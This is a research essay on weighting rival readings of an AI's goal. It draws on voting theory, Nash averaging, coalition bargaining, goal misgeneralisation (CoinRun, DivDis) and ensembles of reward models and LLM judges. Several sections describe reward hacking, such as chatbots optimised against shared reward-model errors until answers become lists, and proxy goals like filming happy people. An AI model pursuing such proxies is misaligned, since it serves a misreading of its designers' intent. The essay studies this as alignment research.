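The chatbot's answers are the candidates in this method, so it suits a designer who asks overseers to choose among readings. When the readings vote on plans instead, a benchmark, which is a collection of tests for comparing AI systems, is a closer parallel. Each test ranks the systems much as a voter ranks candidates, and a skill that two tests measure counts twice.

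*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging. It sets up a game in which one player picks a mix of AI systems to get a high score and an opponent picks a mix of tests to keep the score low. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their own mix, and the opponent's mix gives the weights of the tests. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Under these weights, human players tied with the best AI systems of the time on 54 Atari games. The paper concluded that the systems had seemed better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited the systems.

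For readings, one player would pick plans and the opponent would pick readings. Say there are only two plans, the clinic and the studio. The clinic scores 100 under R1 (make humans happy) and 0 under R2, and the studio scores 0 under R1 and 100 under R2. The opponent's best mix is then half R1 and half R2. Listing R2 twice gives the opponent no new way to lower the score, so R1 keeps its weight of ½ and the two copies of R2 get ¼ each. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, the clone-proof voting method from the last section, extended from votes to scores.

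The protection covers only exact copies, as with the voting rules that Delemazure examined. Suppose the second version of R2 gives the studio 99 points instead of 100. This version is slightly harder to satisfy, so the opponent moves all of R2's weight to it. The weights become 0.497 for R1, 0.503 for the new version and 0 for the original. This barely affects R1, but Balduzzi and colleagues show that the weights can also jump sharply. In one of their examples, three systems beat one another in a cycle while the first gradually gets stronger. At a certain point, the weights jump from ½, 0 and ½ to 1, 0 and 0.

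Nash averaging also cannot take credences into account. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that a method that ignores copies of a test cannot give an important test more weight, and that its results may depend on just a few tests. When the method is applied to readings, the player who picks plans in effect follows maximin, the rule that maximizes the lowest score any reading gives. The far-fetched reading that counts only videos shot on the Moon would therefore get a weight of 100/101 against R1, however unlikely it is that the designers meant it.

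### What should the weights of near-copies satisfy?

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed a method that also covers near-copies. They too treat the tests in a benchmark as voters, and they note that nothing requires a benchmark to give its voters equal weight. Their method needs a distance between every two items and should meet five conditions:

- Positivity: every item gets some weight.
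- Symmetry: if one can exchange items without changing any of the distances, those items get equal weight.
- Clone fairness: items that are very close together get nearly equal weight.
- Continuity: moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of an item hardly changes the weights of items beyond a certain distance from it.

Weighting by the nearest region fails clone fairness. In the square, the original and the newcomer are only 0.1 apart, but the original has a weight of 0.025 and the newcomer has 0.395. Moving the newcomer closer makes this worse, because the original's region shrinks towards nothing. When the two coincide, they share their region equally and the original's weight jumps to 0.1875.

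One might want a stronger condition than locality, under which replacing a reading with a tight cluster of versions gives the whole cluster almost exactly the weight the single reading had, wherever the other readings are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this condition conflicts with the others. Their example, restated for readings, has R1 far from three versions of R2 that are very close together. R1 and a single R2 would get ½ each by symmetry, so the three versions must get about ½ in total. If they form an equilateral triangle, each gets about 1/6.

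Suppose two of the versions are much closer to each other than to the third. The stronger condition treats these two almost as one reading, so the pair gets about 1/4, or about 1/8 each, and the third version gets about 1/4. However small the whole cluster becomes, the third version still gets about twice as much weight as either of the others, which violates clone fairness.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and give up the stronger condition. This makes sense for data that someone might tamper with, since an attacker could otherwise add a near-copy that takes almost all of a genuine item's weight. The case for this choice is weaker for readings. If three versions of R2 agree about nearly every plan, how they divide their weight makes little difference, but whether R1 keeps its half matters a great deal. The division among the versions becomes important only if new options appear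 on which they disagree.

### Letting nearby points vote

The method itself works like a local election. The designer chooses a radius r. Every point in the space that lies within r of at least one reading has one vote, and divides it equally among all the readings within r. A reading's weight is its share of the votes:

weight of x = (1/V) × ∫ 1/n(z) dz, over all points z within r of x

Here n(z) is the number of readings within r of the point z, and V is the total volume of the points that vote. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights meet all five conditions in Euclidean space, where distance is measured in a straight line. Locality then applies to readings more than 2r away from the near-copy.

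Suppose the readings lie on a line and the radius is 1, with two versions of R2 at positions 0 and d, and R1 far away. R1 has the votes of a stretch of length 2. If d is at most 2, the two versions of R2 together have the votes of the stretch from −1 to d + 1, which has length 2 + d. R1's weight is therefore 2/(4 + d).

| Distance d | Weight of R1 | Weight of each version of R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
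| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 or more | 0.333 | 0.333 |

When d is 1, for example, the votes from points between −1 and 0 all go to the first version, those from 0 to 1 are split between the two, and those from 1 to 2 all go to the second. Each version gets 1.5 of the 5 votes.

Extra versions between the first two don't reduce R1's weight, because they don't add any new voters. With a thousand versions between positions 0 and 0.1, R1 would still have a weight of 0.488, while equal weighting would give it about 0.001. The method also handles a chain of near-duplicates, because each reading shares votes only with those near it.

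A family of readings can still gain weight if its members are spread further apart. If there are 11 versions of R2 at positions 0 through 10, they cover a stretch of length 12 and R1's weight falls to 1/7. This is desirable in a benchmark, because more varied tests measure more skills. But a program's ability to produce many different versions of R2 is no reason to think that the designers meant one of them.

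Even exact copies of one reading can lower the weight of another fairly near it. Suppose R2 is at position 0 and R1 is at position 1, so each gets ½. Listing R2 twice lowers R1's weight to 4/9, because each point between them now splits its vote among three readings instead of two. With more copies, R1's weight falls towards ⅓. Preventing this requires a radius of no more than half the distance between R1 and R2.

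### Who chooses the distance and the radius?

Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the user. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that with the nearest-region method, a designer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close, and that the guarantee holds only relative to that choice.

The EPIC distance is a natural candidate for measuring how far apart two readings are. It equals half the straight-line distance between their lists of scores, after each list is shifted to average 0 and scaled to length 1, so the Euclidean theorem applies. With the four original plans (studio, festival, clinic and doing nothing), these lists lie in a three-dimensional space. R2 is about 0.10 from R2A, the version that counts only videos in format A, and R1 is at least 0.83 from both. The table shows R1's weight and the plan with the highest weighted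 sum of scores for several radii.

| Radius | Weight of R1 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.333 | Studio |
| 0.3 | 0.444 | Studio |
| 0.4 | 0.456 | Festival |
| Extremely large | 0.333 | Studio |

The weights return to equal if the radius is so small that no two readings share any voters, or so large that all three share nearly all of them. The method therefore helps only if the designer already has some idea of which distances are small. Between 0.3 and 0.4, what the AI does depends on the exact radius, though the two plans are then within about a point of each other. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that averaging the weights over a range of radii also meets the five conditions. This makes the result less sensitive to any single radius, but someone still has to choose the range.

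The weights also depend on the number of dimensions. In the Paris experiment, each description was a point in 1,500 dimensions, where two balls of radius 1 with centres 0.1 apart share just 5% of their volume. Two near-copies at that distance would count almost as two separate readings, and R1 would get 0.34 instead of the 0.488 it gets on a line. A radius of 10 would raise R1's weight to 0.46. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that copies share their weight once they are close enough. A designer can therefore change the weights by describing the readings with more dimensions, even if all the distances stay the same.

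The distances may also depend on what the AI can do. The archive of old footage increased the EPIC distance between R2 and R2A to 0.46. With a radius of 0.4, this lowers R1's weight from 0.46 to 0.35, unless the designer measures distances over a fixed and broad set of situations.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer present their framework as an extension of the maximum uncertainty principle, which is closely related to the principle of indifference. Giving every point in a space one vote has the same weakness as the principle of indifference, because the weights depend on how one describes the readings. For example, if readings differ in the minimum length of a video, their weights change when one places them on a line by videos per hour instead of by minutes.

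### Using these weights alongside credences

A designer who has credences could also use them by multiplying each reading's credence by its distance-based weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1, but this can discount the copies twice.

Suppose R1 has a credence of 0.5 and ten exact copies of R2 split the other 0.5 equally, 0.05 each. The distance-based weights are also 0.5 for R1 and 0.05 for each copy. Multiplying the credences by these weights gives 0.25 for R1 and 0.0025 for each copy, or 0.025 for all ten. After rescaling, R1 has 10/11 of the weight. Under equal weighting, the copies of R2 would together have had 10/11, so the error is equally large but in the opposite direction.

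Multiplying is correct if a program has rated each reading independently. If it gives 0.5 to R1 and 0.5 to every copy of R2, the products are 0.25 for R1 and 0.025 for each copy, and R1 ends up with half the total weight. One can check whether a program rates readings independently by listing a reading a second time and seeing whether its rating drops. If it does, the copies already share their weight and need no further discount.

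Another approach is to treat every point in the space as a possible reading, whether or not it is on the list. Procaccia and colleagues show that their weighted method approximates what the standard method would do if every possible answer were on the list, with each missing answer represented by the nearest listed answer. A designer could do the same with readings but spread credence unevenly over the space, with more of it where the designers' meaning probably lies. Each listed reading would then get the total credence of the region nearest to it. A near-copy of R2 would take over part of R2's region, and R1 would lose almost nothing. Nobody could mistakenly discount the near-copy twice, because this approach needs no separate discount.

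One drawback is that the division within a family could be as lopsided as in the square, though this is tolerable for versions that agree about nearly everything. It is harder to assign credence to a whole space of possible goals, most of which nobody has written down. Procaccia and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem in the Paris experiment, where they had to decide which points counted as possible answers. They used a cube, though they note that many points in it may not correspond to any reasonable description of Paris. Using only points near the actual descriptions gave similar results.

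### Other kinds of distance and the cost of computing

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's theorem doesn't extend to every kind of distance. With ten video formats, a natural distance between two versions of R2 is the number of formats that only one of them counts. This is a taxicab distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that local voting can violate symmetry for distances of this kind. In their example, swapping two items would leave every distance unchanged, yet the two get different weights.

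The formats have a simple solution because the square root of the number of differences between two of them is the straight-line distance between two corners of a ten-dimensional cube. There may be no such formula if the distances come from overseers' judgments of how similar the readings seem. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave open whether some other method could meet all their conditions using only a table of distances.

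Computing the weights exactly is also impractical for long lists. The regions around n readings can overlap in up to about 2ⁿ combinations, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights from randomly chosen points. By their formula, the basic method needs about 2.9 million points per reading to get every weight within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence when there are ten readings. For the 1,023 selections of ten video formats, it needs about 56 billion points per reading, and an error of 0.01 would still be far too large because the average weight is only about 0.001.

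These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and a smaller sample may often be enough. They don't grow with the number of dimensions, although each point takes longer to check in a larger space. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also give a faster method for estimating a single weight. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the list. A designer who mainly wants to know how much influence R1 keeps could estimate R1's weight alone.

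## Does it help to group similar readings before they bargain?

With distance-based weights, the more alike two readings are, the more they share their influence. A cruder method is to put every version of R2 (make videos of happy humans) into one group, let the group bargain with R1 (make humans happy) as a single party, and then let the members divide what it wins. Labour unions and federal states negotiate in a similar way. Economists have studied this arrangement closely, partly because it can leave the members worse off.

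### A loss for people, a repair for duplicates

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi described a problem known as the joint-bargaining paradox. Three people have to agree on how to divide a dollar, and they get nothing if they fail. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them merge and negotiate as one, there are only two parties, so the merged pair gets half, or a quarter each. The pair loses a sixth of the dollar to the outsider by merging.

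The result looks unfair because each of the two had a separate claim on the money, and bargaining together doesn't weaken either claim. But a second entry for R2 has no claim of its own. Suppose the AI has one unit of resources to divide among three bargainers: R1, R2A (videos in format A only) and R2B (format B only). Each gets a third if they bargain separately. If R2A and R2B merge, R1 gets half again, as it did before R2 was split. A designer wants this correction if R2A and R2B really are versions of one reading.

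The paradox also discourages people from forming groups, but a reading's group is fixed. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, notes that the paradox matters less when membership is fixed. Its example is countries negotiating over greenhouse gases, where each country is a group of local governments.

### One share for each group

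Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, proposed a rule that accepts the paradox. It applies the Nash solution both among the groups and within each group. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, give it as a single formula. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product, over all parties i, of

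(gain of party i)^(1/cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the number of members in i's group. If x goes to people, a to videos in format A and b to videos in format B, the product is x × √a × √b. The group thus enters the bargain with √(ab), the geometric mean of its members' gains. The best agreement has x = ½ and a = b = ¼.

With p groups, each reading in a group of c readings has weight 1/(pc). This makes the rule a weighted Nash solution, like the one that neutralised copies earlier, except that the weights come from the grouping rather than from credences. If all 1,023 selections of video formats are in one group, each has weight 1/2,046 and R1 keeps its half.

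One of the conditions from which Chae and Heidhues derive their rule is that a single delegate can replace a group of interchangeable members without changing what anyone gets. For exact copies, this means that deleting the extra entries doesn't change the outcome.

The rule also follows from a bargaining procedure. Someone draws a group at random, each equally likely, and then draws one of its members to make a proposal. If everyone else accepts, the talks end. If anyone refuses, the procedure usually starts again, but there is a small chance that the talks collapse. Bergantiños and colleagues prove that as this chance shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the one given by the formula.

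### Rules that count the members

In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation of the paradox, which is that people who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one, and this helps the outsiders. Vidal-Puga's own model restores those rights. Each group first agrees on a proposal from one of its members, and then one group's proposal is chosen at random for the other groups to accept or reject. A group's chance of being chosen is proportional to its size, so every individual, grouped or not, is equally likely to have their proposal chosen. In the dollar example, the merged pair now gets two thirds, so the paradox disappears.

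Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* finds a similar cause, which is that a group loses only if it must act as a single player. If members can share their winnings by contract but still bargain for themselves, merging doesn't change how they divide a dollar.

For duplicates, this undoes the repair and puts R1 back at a third. The result is worse in another of Vidal-Puga's examples, where two players can produce 1 together and nothing apart, so they would normally get ½ each. If the second player forms a group with a third player who contributes nothing, the first player's share falls to 4/12, while the second gets 7/12 and the third gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this as a possible effect of real bargaining, since a negotiator who must consult a spouse can be harder to persuade. A duplicate reading also contributes nothing, but nobody has to persuade it separately.

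Vidal-Puga's rule suits distinct readings grouped under one heading, while Chae and Heidhues's rule suits several wordings of one idea. Contentment, smiling and favourable answers on a questionnaire are distinct readings that could all come under "happiness". Each has its own chance of being what the designers meant, so the shared heading shouldn't reduce their combined influence.

Chae and Moulin (2010), in *Bargaining among groups*, derive a family of rules that includes compromises between the two. A group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α of zero or more. If α is 0, every group has equal power, and if α is 1, power is proportional to the number of members. Against a group of c versions of R2, R1 would get 1/(1 + c^α) of the unit. Even an α of 0.1 cuts R1's share from a half to a third when there are 1,023 versions. The same α applies to every group,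 so a group of ten copies of one idea gets the same power as a group of ten different ideas.

### Groups inside groups

Duplicates can also distort the division inside a group. If the R2 group lists R2A twice and R2B once, R1 still gets half under Chae and Heidhues's rule, but format A gets a third of the unit and format B gets a sixth. Putting the two copies of R2A into a subgroup gives each format a quarter. A designer who keeps grouping this way builds a tree whose smallest branches hold exact copies and whose largest hold broad families of readings.

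Voting theory offers a way to build such a tree from the ballots when overseers rank the readings as candidates. It starts from composition consistency, which Berker and colleagues define by comparing two elections. In the first, someone divides the candidates into clone sets, where a candidate without clones can form a set alone. The voting rule chooses among the sets, treating each as one candidate, and then chooses among the members of the winning set. The second election applies the rule once to the full list of candidates. A rule is composition-consistent if both elections always give the same result, whatever the ballots and however the candidates are divided into clone sets. Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones, but that some rules independent of clones are not composition-consistent.

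Instant runoff shows the difference. On the ballots of the 12 overseers from earlier, it chose "make humans feel content" over its clone "make humans smile", although most of them preferred smiling. A two-stage election first merges the two into R1, which gives these ballots:

| Overseers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | R1, R2, R3 |
| 4 | R2, R3, R1 |
| 3 | R3, R1, R2 |

R3 (make people give favourable answers on a questionnaire) is eliminated first, and its three votes go to R1, which beats R2 by 8 to 4. In the second stage, smiling beats contentment, so the two elections choose different versions of R1.

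Schulze's method also fails the stricter condition. In one example, it ties two clones even though 8 of the 15 voters prefer one to the other. Ranked Pairs meets the condition if one fixed voter's ballot breaks all ties, but then the rule no longer treats all voters equally.

### Running a vote down the tree

Clone sets can overlap as well as nest, which complicates the tree. Suppose that 7 of the overseers rank contentment, smiling, R3, R2, and the other 5 rank R2, R3, contentment, smiling. Contentment and smiling form a clone set, as do R3 and R2, but so do contentment, smiling and R3. R3 therefore shares one set with R2 and another with contentment and smiling.

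Berker and colleagues handle this with a PQ-tree, which has two kinds of branching. In an ordered branching, every ballot lists the branches in one fixed order or its reverse, and any run of neighbouring branches is a clone set. Here the trunk is ordered and has three branches: the pair of contentment and smiling, then R3, then R2. In the other kind, the only combination of branches that forms a clone set is all of them together. The ballots determine the whole tree, whichever clones one groups first.

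Berker and colleagues then run a voting rule down the tree, choosing a branch at each level until one candidate remains. At an ordered branching, the rule needs to compare only the first two branches. If the first wins, it would beat all the others, because the same voters prefer it to each of them. If the second wins, most voters rank the branches in reverse order, so the rule chooses the last branch. In the example, the first branch wins by 7 to 5, and contentment then beats smiling unanimously.

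This procedure makes any voting rule composition-consistent, provided that the rule treats all candidates alike. It preserves some good properties, such as always electing a candidate who beats each of the others one on one. But changing a ballot can change the tree, so a reading might lose because an overseer ranked it higher, even if that could never happen under the original rule.

The tree also groups only exact clones, and a single overseer can break up a set of clones. In the Scottish elections that Delemazure examined, even candidates from the same party would not have formed a pair on a tree.

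### The same readings in different groups

R3 can belong to two clone sets without harm in the vote, because the majority picks one end of the order. A bargain divides the resources, so the designer has to decide which group to put R3 in. Like R1, it concerns people rather than footage, but like R2, it concerns outward signs of happiness. The table shows how Chae and Heidhues's rule would divide one unit of resources among R1, R3, R2A and R2B, with equal division at each stage, if nothing done for one reading counts toward another.

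| Groups | R1 | R3 | R2A | R2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| R1 with R3; R2A with R2B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| R1; R3; R2A with R2B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| R1; the other three together | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| R1; the other three, with R2A and R2B as a subgroup | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

R1 gets a quarter if the designer groups it with R3, and half if the designer groups R3 with the videos. R1 also gets a quarter without any groups, so the first grouping doesn't change its share. A programmer who wanted to favour a reading could redraw the groups instead of adding copies of it.

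A program could group the readings by their own preferences, comparing their scores and grouping the closest ones first. The theorem about ballots doesn't apply here, because the readings are now the bargainers. If R3 were at a distance of 0.40 from R1 and 0.41 from the videos, the program would group it with R1. A change of 0.02 in one distance could then move R3 to the other group and double R1's share. The same change would barely affect Berriaud and Wattenhofer's distance-based weights. Where readings form a chain, each close to the next, as they can between R1 and R2, there may be no natural place to divide them.

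### When to average and when to bargain

AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant's series of posts on "geometric rationality" suggests another way to draw the boundaries. In *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational*, an agent can have several utility functions, each with a probability. To judge a plan, it takes the ordinary average of each function over the possible outcomes, and then the geometric mean across the functions. *Unpacking geometric rationality* observes that the second step is a Nash bargain with a disagreement point of zero. Drawing a boundary around a party therefore means deciding what to average before bargaining.

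In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is deciding where to move. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob's preference for Boston is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob's expected outcome is already so good. A couple with one averaged utility function would still choose Boston, since the chance of California would add the same amount to both plans.

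*Respecting your local preferences* considers when several parts of a person should count as one party. In its example, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. There are five possible worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and effort spent on saving the world is five times as effective in world 5 as in world 1. If the part that likes games is a single party that cares about total playing time, the best bargain is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the other three. Garrabrant then splits this part into five parties, each with a weight of 1/15, that each care only about playing in their own world. The person now plays all the time in world 1, half the time in world 2, and so on down to a fifth of the time in world 5.

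The combined weight of the games is one third in both cases, so a split can do harm even when the family's total weight stays fixed. Garrabrant considers the single party a mistake, because someone who wants to play games in this world doesn't see games in another world as a substitute.

For readings, this suggests averaging two of them only if a gain under one would make up for a loss under the other. The designers can judge this, but it can't be worked out from the readings alone, since R2A gives videos in format B no value. If the designers wouldn't mind which format the AI used, R2A and R2B belong in one party. If they wanted happy people, more favourable questionnaire answers would not make up for less happiness, so R1 and R3 should be in separate parties. That gives three parties, so with equal weights R1 gets a third of the unit.

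Averaging also removes a veto that bargaining within a group would keep. Earlier, a version of R2 that counted only secretly filmed videos could block the festival. If that version has 0.2% of the R2 family's weight and the family averages its scores, the festival scores 59.9 for the family instead of 60, and no version can block it. But averaging can also give all of a group's resources to a member that gains only slightly more from each unit. Suppose R1 and R3 average their scores with equal weights, and a unit of resources produces 1 point for R1 or 1.1 for R3. The group's whole share then goes to R3's questionnaires.

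If the designer has credences and the members of each group bargain instead of averaging, the grouping doesn't affect how much each reading gets. Each group gets a share equal to the sum of its members' credences, and the members divide it in proportion to their own. Suppose R1 has a credence of 0.4 and the other three readings have 0.2 each. If R1 and R3 form a group, the group gets 0.6 of the unit and R1 gets two thirds of that, or 0.4. R1 also gets 0.4 if it bargains alone against the other three, and under every other grouping in the table.

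## Do near-duplicates arise when real systems generate the candidates?

If designers wrote out the readings of a goal by hand, they could check for near-copies as they went. An AI whose world model changes would probably have to generate the readings itself, so it matters whether programs tend to produce near-copies. No study has yet counted the readings a system produces when it translates its goal into a new world model. The nearest evidence comes from programs that learn several predictors or reward functions from the same data, and from panels of AI judges. It suggests that near-copies are common unless someone works to prevent them.

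### Asking for candidates that differ

In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Armstrong imagines an agent that can't walk or turn its head. It earns a reward whenever it uses its laser to drag a black cube into the lower right corner of its view, where another agent collects the cube. The agent then becomes able to walk around but learns nothing more about its reward. Under one reading, it should return to its post and carry on. Under another, it should turn its head so that a cube drifts down and to the right across its view. Armstrong wants the agent to generate both kinds of candidate, perhaps with a reward for making them very different. The proposal reports no results. Without a reward for diversity, versions of the second reading could fill the list of candidates, since that reading might count a real cube, a picture of a cube or any dark patch that crosses the view.

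*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method of this kind, DivDis, for programs that classify images. Suppose every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs, or "heads", each of which must label the training images correctly. It also trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled images from a new setting, such as cows in a desert. One head may then learn to recognise the animal and another the background. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that does best on them.

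DivDis trains its heads to be independent rather than to disagree outright, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the first would disagree with it on every input while relying on the same feature.

One of their tests shows how redundant candidates can be without this pressure. In the training photographs, waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The test measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the method handled worst. Averaging two separately trained networks gave 34.8%. Using a few labelled images to pick the better of the two gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to look at the background. DivDis, with two heads, got 82.4%.

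Asking for more candidates doesn't seem to help much. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) increased the number of DivDis heads from two to five on the same bird task, using a different pretrained network. The best head's accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, and with 64 heads performance dropped. They didn't measure how much the heads overlapped, so the extra heads may have been copies, or different but useless. The mix of unlabelled images also mattered a lot. In a separate test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a vehicle, and in training a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. DivDis did best when digit and vehicle were unrelated in the unlabelled images, while a rival method that rewards outright disagreement did best when those images always reversed the training pattern. Changing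 the mix from a method's best one lowered its accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to goals in their paper *CoinRun*. Their agent trained on levels of the platform game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere, without reward information. Their proprietary algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, corresponding to "go right" and "get the coin". The table shows how often each agent got the coin when its position was random.

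| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| Maximises the candidate that a human picked | 71.70% |

This experiment comes closest to a machine-made list of readings, but two readings are too few to show much about duplication. If the algorithm had returned ten versions of "go right" and one of "get the coin", the plain average would have put 10/11 of the weight on going right.

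### Reward models that share their mistakes

Reward models for chatbots are probably a better guide to what happens when nobody asks for diversity. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

The 25 models performed similarly on data like their training data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often. Summaries chosen by groups of five models with different pretraining beat the original system's summaries 90% of the time, compared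 with 87.3% for groups of five that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model.

Even the more varied groups of reward models shared some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to score well with such a group, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. They suggest that training can push a chatbot's output so far from the original data that all the reward models go wrong in the same way. A set of interpretations could likewise look varied in familiar situations but share the same fault in an unfamiliar one.

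Pretraining a model several times is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to build such groups. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions methods that attach several heads to one shared network or train small add-ons to it. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about shared pretraining, these methods probably produce models that are more alike.

In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) put 100 heads on one network and treated them as different valid interpretations of the same preference data. A fixed random component in each head helped keep the heads different from one another. On a benchmark of paired answers, the plain average of the heads was right 87.1% of the time, slightly worse than the original reward model's 88.4%. Reweighting the heads with ten labelled examples from each type of task raised accuracy to 89.7%. The first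 25 heads gave most of the benefit, and gains were small beyond about 50.

The HyRe method gives every head equal weight at first, then multiplies a head's weight by 1/e, or about 0.37, for each example it gets wrong. Suppose that 90 heads express R2 (make videos of happy humans), ten express R1 (make humans happy), and the designers supply examples that only R1 gets right. R1's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 45% after two examples and 69% after three. If R1 and R2 had started with equal shares, one example would have raised R1's share to 73%. A few examples can therefore outweigh a lot of duplication, but only if the designers can say what they want in cases where the interpretations differ.

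### How many independent votes does a panel hold?

Different companies' language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

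Researchers who use panels of models as judges have turned such overlaps into an effective number of independent votes. Suppose that a panel has k judges, the errors of each have variance σ², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

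The value of n is k when there is no correlation and 1 when correlation is perfect, however many judges there are. In practice, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the effective number of votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

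When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. By the same formula, ten human labels per item were equivalent to about 5.8 independent labels.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on pairs of answers. The table gives their results for four panels on the same 400 pairs.

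| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the lowest effective number was right most often, because its members were individually much more accurate. A judge who is often wrong adds little by being independent, and an implausible reading likewise adds little by being different. A generator that rewards only diversity will tend to favour odd candidates, which differ from the others partly because nobody would have meant them.

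Hossain and colleagues also trained the same model as a judge twice, changing only the random seed. Adding the second version to a panel raised the effective number by 0.11, although a rule of one vote per judge would still give that near-copy a full vote.

### Why the formula doesn't count readings

The judges in these studies were trying to find an answer the researchers already knew. Rival readings differ on what counts as a right answer, so computing their error correlations requires first deciding which reading is right.

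Using the correlation of their scores instead can make two readings count as more than two. In the earlier table of plans, the scores of R1 and R2 had a correlation of −0.39, so the formula gives 2/(1 − 0.39), or about 3.3. A count above two makes sense for judges, because averaging their scores cancels opposite errors. But averaging opposite goals just gives the AI less reason to do anything, without making the result more accurate.

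Suppose instead that a list has one copy of R1 and nine of R2, and that R1 and R2 are uncorrelated. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.8, and the effective number is about 1.2. That is a useful warning of heavy duplication, but the list holds two readings. The formula gives 1.2 because it weights every entry equally, so the copies of R2 dominate. If R1 has a weight of ½ and the nine copies of R2 share the other ½, the version of the formula for unequal weights gives exactly 2. Finding those weights requires checking the individual correlations to see which entries are copies.

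Lee, Williams and colleagues report an effective number too, but theirs measures how evenly the weight is spread over the heads. A hundred identical heads with equal weights would get the highest possible value, so it can't detect duplicates.

A designer therefore can't use the figures of 2.18 and 3.75 to predict how many readings a generated list would contain. But the overlap arose because systems that learn from similar data pick up similar habits, and that cause also applies to generated lists.

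### Balancing two sources that conflict

The number of candidates matters less if the designer fixes how much influence each source has. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One program learns a reward function from her words, another learns a different one from her behaviour, and at least one program gives high probability to a wrong reward function. Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods. Every possible reward function fits at least one source very badly, so all the products would be tiny, and rescaling them could give a meaningless answer.

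Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces a spread of reward functions instead:

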